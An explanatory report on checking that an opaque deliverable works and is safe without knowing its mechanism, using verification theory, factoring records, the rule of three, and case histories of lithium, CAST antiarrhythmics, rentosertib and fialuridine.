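# Verifying that an answer works and is safe without understanding why it works

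## What it means to check an answer without understanding it

Verification means finding out whether a thing does what its supplier claims. Often the person checking also understands why it works. For example, an engineer reviews a bridge by redoing the calculations, and a referee reads a mathematical proof line by line. But a check can also succeed when nobody receiving the thing knows why it works. Regulators have approved medicines when no one could explain how they acted in the body, and a computer can confirm each step of a proof that no mathematician yet understands.

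A very capable AI system might provide a treatment for a disease or a design for a chip without an explanation. There may be no explanation that a person could follow, or the system's operators may withhold it because it would be dangerous to spread. For example, a full account of why an antiviral drug works might also show how to make a virus that resists it. A foreign laboratory or a company with a trade secret could also provide a result without explaining it. In each case, the recipient must decide whether to use the result, and would like to know beforehand that it works and does no serious harm.

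In this report, a deliverable is whatever the supplier hands over for use, such as a drug, a proof, a program, a design or a plan. Its mechanism is the chain of causes or reasoning steps that produces its effect. A deliverable is opaque when the people who use and check it do not know its mechanism, even if the supplier does.

### What understanding would add

"Understanding" an answer can mean at least three things: knowing the mechanism, being able to predict how the answer will behave in new conditions (such as a higher dose, an older patient or an untried input), or being able to build a variant that also works. Someone can have one of these without another. People can build variants without knowing the mechanism, as breeders did when they produced new kinds of wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee prediction either.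 Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air but still cannot forecast the weather on a given day three months ahead.

Someone deciding whether to use a drug or a program usually cares most about predicting what it will do. A patient doesn't need to understand the biochemistry or design a second drug, but does need some assurance that the next dose will act like the earlier ones. Much of the disagreement about opaque deliverables is about whether tests and proofs alone can provide that assurance, or whether it requires understanding the mechanism.

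Whether an answer can be checked without understanding it may well differ for efficacy and for safety. Efficacy is whether the answer does what was requested, which is normally one effect that someone can write down in advance, such as shrinking a tumour or sorting a list. Safety is the absence of every serious harm, including harms nobody thought to list. A program may sort a list perfectly and also send it to a stranger, and no test of the sorting will reveal that.

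Drug trials show the same imbalance. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that most studies designed for efficacy lack the statistical power to settle safety questions. Investigators also tend to define safety outcomes less precisely at the outset than efficacy outcomes. If doctors in a trial apply the criteria for liver damage inconsistently, at random and equally in both groups, the errors usually shrink the measured difference between drug and placebo, which makes a harmful drug look safer than it is.

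### Three ways to check

All three ways of checking involve a prover, which supplies an answer and evidence for it, and a verifier, which checks the evidence. The three ways differ in what the evidence is and how much it covers.

In testing, the verifier tries the deliverable on some cases and infers how it will behave in the rest. A clinical trial is a test with a comparison group, which lets the verifier separate the drug's effect from what would have happened anyway. The prover only has to hand over the deliverable. Testing can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. For example, a patient who develops a rash will report it even if the protocol doesn't mention rashes. The weakness of testing is that conclusions about the untested cases depend on statistics and on some assumptions about the world.

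A certificate is data supplied with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm a stated property of the answer. The verifier first needs a specification, which is an exact statement of the property to check. For a program, the certificate can be a formal proof. *Lecture*, a set of notes on verification from a University of Washington operating systems course, describes the result as a mechanical proof that an implementation meets its specification, assuming the proof checker is correct. Such a proof can cover every possible input, which testing does not. But it covers only the stated property, so if the specification for the sorting program omits secrecy, the proof does not establish it.

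The proof checker is normally one part of a check's trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the check's result to be reliable. The base normally also includes the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the hardware, and the definitions in the specification. Engineers try to keep it small. Firsov and Livshits argue in *The Ouroboros of ZK* for formally verifying the verifiers themselves, partly to shrink this base. Some of it always remains, because no program can confirm that a specification captures what its users wanted.

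In an interactive proof, the verifier becomes convinced of a claim by asking the prover random questions. Suppose someone claims to taste a difference between two brands of cola that the verifier can't taste. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide which brand to pour, then asks the person which it is. Someone who can taste the difference will be right every time, but someone who is guessing has only a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, the verifier has good reason to believe the claim, even though they still can't taste the difference. Some interactive proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true, which makes them relevant when an explanation would be dangerous.

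The cola test has the two properties that computer scientists require of any checking procedure. It is complete, because it accepts a true claim when the prover supplies proper evidence, and it is sound, because it rejects a false claim except with a stated small probability, here one in a million. Soundness protects the verifier from a dishonest prover. In this example, it depends on hiding the coin toss from the prover, because a prover who could see it would pass without tasting anything.

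### Factoring: a hard search with an easy check

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, and factoring is the standard example. Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. A person factoring 8,051 with no hint can try the primes in order, 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and will reach the first divisor, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. A person given the answer 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8,051. A solver could also find the factors quickly by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The person checking does not need to know that trick or whether the solver used it.

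The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. According to *Factoring Is Probably Not NPC*, a set of University of Maryland lecture slides, the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons offered the number 8,616,460,799 in the 1870s and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know its factors. They are now known to be 89,681 and 96,079, which anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator.

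The modern counterparts of Jevons's number are the RSA challenge numbers, products of two large primes that the company RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991. RSA encryption depends on such products being hard to factor, and the challenge was a way to measure how hard. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) estimates that this took roughly 2,700 core-years of computing, spread over tens of thousands of machines. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 digits. He used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. It was the second factoring record in 16 days (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days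 After RSA-260*).

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) contains little more than the three numbers needed to check its answer: the challenge number and two factors of 135 digits each. Long multiplication on paper would take 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit products, and a computer finishes in far less than a second. A reader can start the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. Comparing endings would miss some false answers, but the full multiplication accepts every true pair of factors and rejects every false one, with no probability of error to state. The verifier needs to trust only a multiplication program and a correct copy of the challenge number, and can repeat the calculation with a different program on a different machine.

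The specification matters even here, because multiplying two numbers to get RSA-896 shows that they are factors but not that they are prime. Primality is a separate property with its own certificates. The short essay *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions two kinds, Pratt certificates and elliptic-curve certificates, which a verifier can check quickly even when the original proof of primality took a lot of computing.

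Whether checking is generally easier than finding is disputed, and for many tasks it is harder. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay about training AI on checkable tasks, gives the example of a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and would take years to verify. Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. A single solution shows that a problem can be solved, but a search that finds none may have stopped too soon. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* notes that a certificate of infeasibility is sometimes available for a mathematical problem. A safety claim is also a claim of this kind, because it says that no patient, input or condition of use will bring out a serious harm. Nobody has such a certificate for a drug, so the verifier has to rely on a number of trials in which nothing went wrong.

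### The rule of three

How much a clean record is worth can be worked out. Let *p* be the true probability that a single trial shows the harm, and let *n* be the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The verifier looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, and treats anything higher as implausible:

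(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

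| Rate of harm to rule out | Clean trials needed, by the rule | Exact figure | Chance that 3,000 trials miss a harm of this rate | People harmed per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 299 | practically none | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,995 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 29,956 | 74% | 100 |

For a verifier, a harm is rare if a test of practical size will probably not show it. A trial with 3,000 patients is large by most standards, but it would miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients about three times out of four. If a million people then took the drug, about a hundred of them would suffer that harm.

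As in the cola test, each extra round multiplies the chance of a wrong acceptance by a fixed factor, but here the factor is much closer to 1. A taster who is only guessing fails each round half the time, so twenty rounds are plenty. A drug that harms 1 patient in 10,000 shows no harm in the other 9,999, and the verifier cannot change the patients to make the harm appear more often.

The rule also rests on three assumptions, which in practice cause more trouble than the algebra. The first is that the trials are independent. Thirty patients who take ten doses each do not count as 300 independent trials if the harm depends on a patient's genes, and running a program a thousand times on the same input is closer to one trial than to a thousand.

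The trials must also match the conditions of use. Drug trials select patients by set criteria, and Hammad and colleagues add that volunteers may be more health-conscious than other patients or have more advanced disease. A trial that finds no harm limits the estimated risk only for people like its participants. For software, the match can fail completely, because an attacker will pick the one input in a billion that causes the failure.

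Finally, the harm has to be detectable during the trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the investigators followed and for how long. The rule uses only the number of patients. If a harm takes a year to appear and the trial lasts three months, following 30,000 patients will reveal no more of it than following 300.

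Many harms also have a background rate, so even a harmless drug should not be expected to have a clean record. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* reports on a safety study of an inhaled painkiller. The investigators planned on 1,250 treated patients. If none had a liver event, the rule would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 liver events in a group of that size anyway, so they added comparison groups of patients who did not receive the drug. They then had to tell two rates apart, and the simple rule is not enough for that.

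A verifier can get more out of a small sample with no observed harm by using what is already known. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for doing this with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst states a prior estimate and updates it on the data. It holds that prior information is especially valuable when the count of events is zero. Suppose 2,700 patients have taken a closely related drug without harm. If the verifier is justified in counting them in full, 300 unharmed patients on the new drug bring the upper bound on the rate of harm down to about 1 in 1,000. If not, the bound stays at about 1 in 100. Whether counting them is justified depends on whether the two drugs act in the same way, which the verifier does not know when the new drug is opaque.

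## Lithium: efficacy shown by trials while the mechanism stays unknown

Doctors have prescribed lithium salts for more than half a century to treat bipolar disorder, an illness with episodes of mania and depression. Nobody knows how lithium works, including the people who supply it. The active ingredient is a simple ion, with no inventor who could explain it. The case for prescribing it therefore depends on trials.

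### How lithium came into psychiatry

In the late 1940s John Cade, a psychiatrist near Melbourne, suspected that mania came from an excess of some substance in the body. *The Rise of a Legend* (Fountoulakis, 2025) describes his experiments in a disused hospital kitchen. Cade injected patients' urine into guinea pigs, wrongly concluded that urine from manic patients was especially poisonous, and began testing its components. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The animals became lethargic, which Cade took for a calming effect. Later investigators could reproduce the effect only with large toxic doses, so the guinea pigs were probably showing early signs of poisoning.

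Cade took lithium for two weeks to check that it was safe, then gave it to ten patients with mania. All ten improved, and five went home. According to Schioldann's history of the trial, Cade also treated six patients with schizophrenia and three with melancholia. In *Lithium salts in the treatment of psychotic excitement*, Cade (1949) speculated that a lack of lithium in the body might help to cause mania. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the discovery "a comedy of errors" because the theories that led to it were completely false.

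The first of the ten patients died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade gave up the drug. Two other researchers in Melbourne, Charles Noack and Edward Trautner, made it safer by measuring the lithium in patients' blood and adjusting the dose. None of their 100 patients suffered serious poisoning, and all but one of the 30 or more with mania improved.

Neither study had a comparison group, and mania often subsides without treatment. In 1954 the Danish physician Mogens Schou and three colleagues published a more rigorous trial with 38 manic patients. According to Lees, in *Lithium*, some patients knowingly took lithium, while others switched between lithium and a placebo every 14 days without knowing which they were taking. Schou, in *My journey with lithium*, recalls rolling a die to assign treatments, although Fountoulakis describes a coin. Fourteen patients clearly improved, 18 possibly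 did and six did not. The "possible" group included patients who had improved distinctly but might have recovered anyway. Few doctors took notice. *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* quotes a standard 1960 pharmacology textbook as stating that lithium "has no therapeutic applications".

Schou and another Danish doctor, Poul Baastrup, then asked whether lithium could prevent new episodes. In 1967 they reported that patients had relapsed about every 8 months before starting lithium, and only every 60 to 85 months while taking it. Two psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London, Aubrey Lewis and Michael Shepherd, called the preventive effect a myth. Fountoulakis thinks they were probably right that the method was weak, although later research confirmed the effect.

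Baastrup, Schou and their colleagues answered in 1970 with a double-blind discontinuation trial, in which investigators secretly switch some patients already taking a drug to a placebo. If those patients relapse more often than those who stay on it, the drug was probably protecting them, but stopping a drug suddenly can itself bring on a relapse. The US Food and Drug Administration also licensed lithium for mania in 1970.

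### Why a randomized trial needs no mechanism

The 1967 results had another possible explanation. Patients tend to start a preventive drug after a bad period, and bipolar disorder comes and goes, so a calmer period might have followed whatever they took. A well-supported mechanism would have made this explanation less likely, but a randomized trial can rule it out even when the mechanism is unknown.

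The investigators first assign the drug at random. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene, unknown to anyone, that makes relapse more likely. If a doctor chose the patients for each group, the carriers might end up mostly in one group. If the investigators randomly assign 110 patients to each group, the shares of carriers in the two groups will differ by less than about 13 percentage points in 95 trials out of 100. With 11,000 in each group, they will differ by less than about 1.3 points. The same calculation applies to every other cause of relapse, so the investigators don't need to know what the causes are.

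A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it, so a trial uses a group that does not take it, called the control arm, to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without the drug. If the illness would have eased anyway, it eases in both groups, and the difference between them still measures the drug's effect.

Expectations could still produce a difference between the groups. A patient who believes in a drug may feel better, and a doctor who believes in it may overlook early signs of relapse. Blinding keeps both from knowing who received the drug, so their expectations affect the two groups equally.

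Finally, the investigators write down in advance which outcome will decide whether the drug works. This primary endpoint is the trial's specification. Without it, they could compare twenty outcomes and report the best one. If each outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive and the outcomes are independent, a useless drug has about a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one of the twenty.

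### BALANCE: lithium, valproate or both

*Lithium plus valproate combination therapy versus monotherapy for relapse prevention* (BALANCE investigators, 2010) reports BALANCE, the largest trial directly comparing lithium with valproate, an epilepsy drug that doctors also use for bipolar disorder. The investigators recruited 459 patients at 41 sites in four countries. All of them first took both drugs, usually for four to eight weeks. The investigators then randomly assigned 330 of them, 110 to each group, to continue with lithium, valproate or both, and followed them for up to two years. The primary endpoint was the start of any new treatment for an emerging mood episode.

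In the lithium group 65 patients (59.1%) reached that endpoint, compared with 76 (69.1%) in the valproate group. The estimated advantage of lithium is therefore 10.0 percentage points. To see how far chance might have moved this figure, a reader can calculate its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

√(0.591 × 0.409 / 110 + 0.691 × 0.309 / 110) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points

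The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 12.6 points, either way, from −2.6 to 22.6 points. If investigators repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so on the simple count lithium might be no better than valproate.

The BALANCE investigators used a method that also accounts for when each patient relapsed and how long each stayed in the trial. It gives a hazard ratio, which compares the rates of relapse in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The ratio for lithium against valproate was 0.71, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.00, which is barely statistically significant. Belmaker finds this unconvincing, and a result that depends so much on the method of analysis is weak evidence that lithium is the better drug.

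The comparison between both drugs and valproate alone is more informative about lithium itself, because both groups took valproate and only one also took lithium. In the combined group, 59 patients (54%) reached the endpoint. The hazard ratio was 0.59 (interval 0.42 to 0.83), so adding lithium appears to have prevented relapses. Sudden withdrawal is unlikely to explain the difference, because the investigators reduced the discontinued drug over four weeks and the results were broadly similar when they left out the first three months. It remained unclear whether adding valproate to lithium helps (hazard ratio 0.82, interval 0.58 to 1.17).

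The design was vulnerable to bias because patients and doctors knew which treatment each patient was taking, and the endpoint depended partly on a doctor's decision to start a new treatment. The reviewers of each event did not know the patient's group, but they could not undo a decision that a doctor's expectations had already influenced. The investigators also changed the endpoint in August 2005, four years after recruitment began. The original endpoint, hospital admission, would have required 1,068 patients, and the new one required 345. Ethics and monitoring committees approved the change. Hospital admissions were also significantly rarer with both drugs together than with valproate alone, which makes it less likely that the choice of endpoint produced the result.

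### The Veterans Affairs trial on suicidal events

Many psychiatrists also believe that lithium prevents suicide. *Effectiveness of lithium in subjects with treatment-resistant depression and suicide risk* cites a review of 48 randomized trials in which the odds of suicide were 87% lower on lithium than on placebo (interval 34% to 97%). Most of those trials were designed to measure outcomes other than suicide.

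The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a double-blind trial to test the belief directly. Katz, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Lithium Treatment in the Prevention of Repeat Suicide-Related Outcomes in Veterans*, enrolled veterans with depression or bipolar disorder who had recently survived a suicide attempt or a similar crisis. In addition to their usual care, 255 veterans received lithium and 264 received a placebo. Over a year, 65 veterans on lithium (25.5%) and 62 on placebo (23.5%) had another suicide-related event, which included suicide attempts and hospital admissions to prevent them. The hazard ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.55.

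The investigators planned to recruit 1,862 veterans but stopped early because continuing was very unlikely to show a benefit. Recruitment was difficult partly because many clinicians thought lithium's effectiveness was already established. The interval still excludes the 37% reduction that the trial was designed to detect, at least for lithium as these veterans took it. Only 88 of the 519 participants took at least 80% of their pills, and only about half of the blood tests in the lithium group showed a level of at least 0.5 milliequivalents per litre. The target was 0.6 to 0.8.

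Katz and colleagues also checked the blinding by asking the prescribing clinicians to guess who had received lithium. Those who guessed could barely tell the groups apart, as they guessed lithium for 69% of the patients on lithium and 62% of the patients on placebo.

Only three people in the trial died by suicide, one on lithium and two on placebo, which was too few to show whether lithium prevents such deaths. Pooling trials does not easily solve this problem. Nabi, Stansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of lithium on suicide and suicidal behaviour*, point out that earlier reviews left out relevant data because such rare events are hard to combine statistically. The trials therefore give much stronger evidence for lithium's effect on relapse than for its effect on suicide.

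### Three proposed mechanisms

Belmaker, who has studied lithium's biochemistry for decades, describes three main theories of how lithium works and finds none established. One is that lithium blocks production of cyclic AMP, a molecule that carries signals inside cells. Belmaker's laboratory observed this in patients at ordinary doses. But in experiments on rat brain tissue, the effect depended heavily on how much magnesium was present, and nobody has used the theory to develop a better drug.

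A more influential theory concerns inositol, which nerve cells use in signalling. Lithium blocks an enzyme that recycles inositol, so very active cells might run short of it and become less active while other cells carried on as normal. This would explain how lithium could quiet an overactive brain and leave a healthy one mostly unaffected. If the theory is right, another drug that blocks the enzyme should act like lithium. Ebselen blocks it and lowers inositol in the brain, but in 2020 Belmaker's laboratory reported that ebselen failed to reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests.

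The third theory is that lithium works by inhibiting GSK-3, an enzyme with many roles in metabolism and cell survival. Lithium inhibits the enzyme at a concentration of about 2 millimoles per litre, roughly twice the highest level that BALANCE allowed in patients' blood. The inhibition may therefore contribute more to lithium's toxicity than to its benefits.

Belmaker notes that researchers in each period found lithium acting on whatever system was then fashionable, from brain chemicals in the 1960s to genes in the 1990s. Lithium may work in several ways at once, or bipolar disorder may be several illnesses that respond for different reasons.

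Because lithium's mechanism is unknown, doctors have no laboratory test to predict which patients will respond, so they have to try the drug and see. Chemists also have no rational way to design a safer version. Cade tried salts of rubidium, cerium and strontium, hoping to find one, but none worked.

### A convincing mechanism and a harmful drug

In the 1980s, heart specialists faced the opposite situation, with a plausible mechanism for two drugs but no proof that they helped patients live longer. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress such beats, so it seemed reasonable that they would prevent deaths.

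The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who first tried one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients entered the randomized comparison with placebo. This selection favoured the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had not suppressed.

The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The encainide comparison had 432 patients on the drug and 425 on placebo, and the flecainide comparison had 323 and 318.

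| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 7.2, calculated as for BALANCE), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor treating a few dozen patients would probably not have noticed the extra deaths, because some people die after a heart attack anyway. Milder problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning.

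The mechanism was partly right, since the drugs did suppress the extra beats, but the assumption that suppressing them would prevent deaths was wrong. If the investigators had chosen suppression as their endpoint, the drugs would have passed the trial and gone on killing patients. Suppression would have been a surrogate endpoint, meaning one that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Choosing a surrogate endpoint builds a belief about mechanism into the specification. CAST counted deaths, so its result did not depend on that belief. In 1991 the investigators still did not know why the drugs had killed people, but they could stop using them without knowing.

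### What the trials did not establish

Like CAST, the lithium trials leave open whether their results apply to other kinds of patient. BALANCE randomized only people who had already tolerated both drugs, and 129 of the 459 who started left before randomization. The Veterans Affairs trial identified 21,887 veterans with a recent crisis and randomized 521. Of the 519 who took the study medication, 84% were men and 15% had bipolar disorder. BALANCE also excluded pregnant women, and the five women who became pregnant during the trial stopped taking the drugs, so it provided little evidence about the risks in pregnancy.

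Lees notes that the effective dose of lithium is close to the toxic range. At about the time of Cade's paper, some American heart patients died after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. Diuretics, which increase urine output, can cause lithium to build up in the blood. The Veterans Affairs trial excluded people taking most types of diuretic, so its results cannot show that taking lithium with those drugs is safe.

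Trials miss other harms because they end too soon or don't measure them. Schou's 1954 trial tested whether mania subsided over a few weeks. In 1968 Schou and colleagues reported goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, in patients taking lithium. Fountoulakis credits a New York group under Samuel Gershon with identifying lithium's interference with the gland, which controls metabolism. In the 1970s, doctors examined kidney tissue from long-term patients and found evidence of lasting damage. Katz and colleagues saw no irreversible damage to the kidneys or thyroid in their trial, but it lasted only a year.

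To weigh this harm against the benefit, doctors have to combine different kinds of evidence. *A decision analysis of long-term lithium treatment* took its relapse rates for lithium and valproate from BALANCE, but that two-year trial could not measure the risk of kidney failure after decades of use. Doctors can watch for kidney damage from lithium through regular blood tests and change the treatment if it appears. Some other drugs, such as the hepatitis treatment fialuridine, have caused delayed harm that appeared too late for stopping the drug to help.

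### How AI-designed drugs are judged

Drugs designed with AI go through the same kinds of trial. The best-known example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Insilico used AI both to pick the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a double-blind phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. The investigators randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks.

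The primary endpoint was the share of patients with side effects. The investigators also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. In the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose, that volume rose by an average of 98 millilitres (confidence interval 11 to 186). In the 17 on placebo, it fell by an average of 20 millilitres (confidence interval −116 to 76). The result is promising, but the groups were small and the intervals overlap. The trial could also reveal little about rare harms. Even if none of the 54 patients who took rentosertib suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would only put its rate below about 1 in 18.

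In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators usually require before approval. The company described it as the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. If so, no such drug had completed the usual route to approval by December 2026. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that few AI drugs have reached clinical trials. Those tested so far do better than other drugs in phase 1, the first tests in people, but the advantage may not last in later phases. One of them, a treatment that Verge Genomics had identified for the nerve disease ALS, did not get past an early trial.

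Rentosertib's developers know which enzyme it blocks and have reasons to think that blocking it reduces scarring, even if they cannot fully explain why the software chose that molecule. They can therefore look for harms in other tissues where the enzyme is active, which nobody could do for lithium. Regulators sometimes rely partly on knowledge of how a treatment works, as they did for a gene editor made for a single infant. But the developers of encainide and flecainide also knew what their drugs did to the heartbeat, and it still took a trial that counted deaths to show that the drugs were harmful.

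## Fialuridine: a harm that appeared after the tests had been passed

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral liver infection that can lead to scarring and cancer. In 1993 it killed five of the fifteen patients in a trial at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Before that trial, researchers had tested it in four animal species and in two studies in patients. Its developers understood how it stopped the virus from multiplying, but nobody knew what else it did inside human cells. The fullest account is the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US health department commissioned after the deaths.

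### The tests before 1993

Fialuridine is a nucleoside analogue, a molecule that resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When a virus copies its DNA, the drug gets into the new strand and interferes with the copying. Patients badly needed such a drug because the only approved treatment, interferon, required injections and suppressed the virus in about a third of them.

Researchers first gave fialuridine to mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. In the longest study, mice received it daily for six months, about as long as the treatment later planned for patients. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, 40 times the highest daily dose in the 1993 trial, the mice showed no effects. At 150 milligrams per kilogram, 12 of 40 mice died, and the drug damaged their kidneys. Very high doses also harmed the heart and bone marrow in other species. A few animals had slightly raised liver enzymes, but the Institute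 of Medicine concluded that none of these results pointed to the harm patients later suffered.

Accounts differ on how many people had taken the drug before the 1993 trial. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), a review of two disastrous drug trials, gives 43, while *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* gives 67. The Institute of Medicine's chronology explains the difference. In the first study, 43 people with HIV, many of whom also had hepatitis B, took fialuridine for two weeks. In the second, 24 people with hepatitis B alone took it for four weeks, for a total of 67 people.

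All 24 patients in the second study finished the treatment with mild side effects, and the amount of virus in the blood fell by 70% to 95% at the three highest doses. Four months after his last dose, one of the patients, a 59-year-old man, died of liver failure following a gallbladder operation. The investigators found the case puzzling and discussed it with outside pathologists and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before going further. They attributed the death to the surgery, but it now counts as the first clear death from fialuridine.

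Even if none of the 67 people had been harmed, the rule of three would only have put the rate of any given harm below about 1 in 22. That limit would also have applied only to harms that appear during or soon after two to four weeks of treatment.

### The trial

The virus came back in most patients in the second study, so the NIH investigators, led by Jay Hoofnagle, planned a 24-week course. They randomly assigned patients to 0.10 or 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, with no placebo group. Ten patients, all of whom had taken the drug in the four-week study, started between late March and 21 April 1993. Five more started in June.

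For eight weeks, the amount of virus fell steeply and the patients reported only mild side effects. Then nausea, vomiting and abdominal cramps became more common, and by mid-June three patients had stopped taking the drug. On 22 June the investigators met a representative of Eli Lilly, the company developing fialuridine, and decided to continue for another week. The virus had become undetectable in six of the first ten patients, and the side effects did not seem severe enough to justify stopping.

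Three days later, one of the patients who had stopped went to an emergency room in Virginia with a failing liver and lactic acid building up in his blood. He had taken his last dose 17 days earlier. The investigators saw that his case resembled that of the man who had died after the previous study, and the next morning they began calling every patient to tell them to stop taking fialuridine.

By then it was too late for many of the patients. According to the Institute of Medicine, a 52-year-old man came to NIH on 26 June with no new complaints and a liver that was still working well. Over the next two weeks his liver failed, and he died on 16 July. Of the ten patients who had taken the drug for more than two months, seven developed liver failure and the other three had milder liver damage. The five who had started in June had no symptoms.

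Seven patients in this trial developed liver failure. *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995), the original report, states that five of them died and two survived after liver transplants. Three of the five who died had also received transplants. The chemistry review that gives the correct number of earlier patients wrongly states that seven people died in this trial.

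The length of treatment seems to have mattered more than the total dose. One man took 1,353 milligrams over 28 days in the earlier study and had little more than mild nausea. A woman in the 1993 trial took less than half that amount across two courses, most of it over a much longer period, and developed liver failure. The man also joined the 1993 trial, took a lower daily dose for 75 days, and died.

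### Warnings with another explanation

Doctors usually detect liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak from injured liver cells into the blood. But in hepatitis B, these enzymes also rise when a treatment is working, because the immune system is destroying infected cells. The investigators and the FDA therefore left enzyme levels out of the rules for reducing or stopping the dose. They did not want to take patients off the drug just as it began to cure them.

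A stricter rule might not have helped, even though this looks like a fatal mistake. In the seven patients with liver failure, one of the main enzymes rose on average to less than twice its starting level. Bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, rose sharply, but in several patients it was still normal when they stopped taking the drug.

Public Citizen (1993), an American advocacy group, argued that the deaths were preventable. In the three earlier trials of fialuridine and a closely related drug, 29% of participants had raised liver enzymes or signs of liver or pancreas damage. Doctors had attributed each case to another infection or medicine, and nobody had added them up. Four people in the two-week study had taken a second course, and three of them died within months. Lilly was also testing the drug on 16 healthy volunteers in the same spring, and two had sharp rises in liver enzymes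 after one or two small doses. They did not have hepatitis, so the rises could not be a sign that the treatment was working. Public Citizen accused Lilly of failing to report this in time.

The Institute of Medicine found no negligence. It noted that the two volunteers had no symptoms and had taken far less of the drug than earlier patients. It also estimated how many deaths to expect in each trial from the patients' existing illnesses, and found convincing evidence of more deaths than expected only in the last trial, which had already stopped by then.

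Public Citizen's best evidence comes from the four patients who took a second course, three of whom died, because the new trial was about to give eleven people a second course. But all four had HIV as well as hepatitis B, and the three deaths had other plausible causes. A comparison group in the earlier studies might have separated the drug's effects from those of the illness. Without one, the investigators had to judge each death on its own, and each had a reasonable explanation that did not involve fialuridine.

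### How the drug damaged the liver

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy. They have a small amount of their own DNA, which encodes some of the proteins they need to produce energy. A separate enzyme copies this DNA. Jolly, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*, describe how fialuridine interferes with the copying. The drug enters the mitochondria, becomes chemically active, and takes the place of the normal building block in the growing DNA strand. When several units of the drug are in a row, the enzyme can no longer copy the strand.

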